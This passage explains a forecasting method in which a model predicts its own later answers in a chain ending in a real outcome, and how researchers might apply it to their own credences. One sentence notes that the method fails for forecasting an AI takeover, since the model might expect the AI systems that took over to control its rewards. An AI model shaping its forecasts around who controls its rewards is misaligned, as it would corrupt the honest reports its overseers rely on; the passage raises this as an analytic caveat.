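| Date | What the model predicts | What the developers compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | What it will say on 7 September | Its answer on 7 September |
| 7 September | What it will say on 7 October | Its answer on 7 October |
| 7 October | Who will win | The election result |

The model is rewarded for each prediction within about a month. In October, it does best by forecasting the election accurately. In September, it does best by predicting that October forecast, which means using all the information it already has about the election. The same reasoning applies in August. Arun compares the method to temporal difference learning, a standard way of training AI systems in which each estimate moves part of the way towards the next one.

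The chain must end in a real outcome, because otherwise the model could give any answer as long as its later answers agreed. Biases can also accumulate. If a model leans 2 points towards optimism at every step and predicts that its later answers will too, its first answer in a ten-step chain could be 20 points too optimistic. Training should reduce this, because the bias produces a visible error at each step. Arun also warns that a published forecast may help to bring about what it predicts. The method is a poor fit for forecasting an AI takeover, since the model might predict that the AI systems that took over would control its rewards.

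A researcher can also make the yearly comparison for their own credences. Each January, they write down the average credence they expect to have in a claim the following January. If they are at 10% and expect to be at 15%, they have already found the inconsistency that Carlsmith describes. If they predict 10% and end up at 15%, the change may just reflect new evidence. But if their credences on many unrelated claims keep rising above what they predicted, they are probably reacting to evidence later than they should. Squared error is a suitable penalty because it rewards people for giving their average expectation (10% in the waterfall example) instead of the most likely value (8%).

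The incentive carries over less well to people. They remember their predictions and choose their later credences, so a researcher can get a perfect score by refusing to change their mind. An AI model in a chain could also keep its predictions fixed, but it would be penalized when the real outcome arrived. A researcher predicting their own beliefs about extinction by 2100 will probably never be scored against the real outcome, and nobody could do the scoring if extinction happened. People also make far fewer forecasts than a model makes in training, so they have less chance to discover and correct a small bias.

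The method is therefore most useful to people for claims that take perhaps three to ten years to resolve. A researcher could start with the dangerous-abilities question in 2026, predict their own credence for each following January, and score the last one against the answer in 2030. After doing this for enough unrelated questions, they could compare the yearly errors with the final ones. Small yearly errors followed by large final ones would suggest that they predicted their own opinions well but not the actual outcomes.
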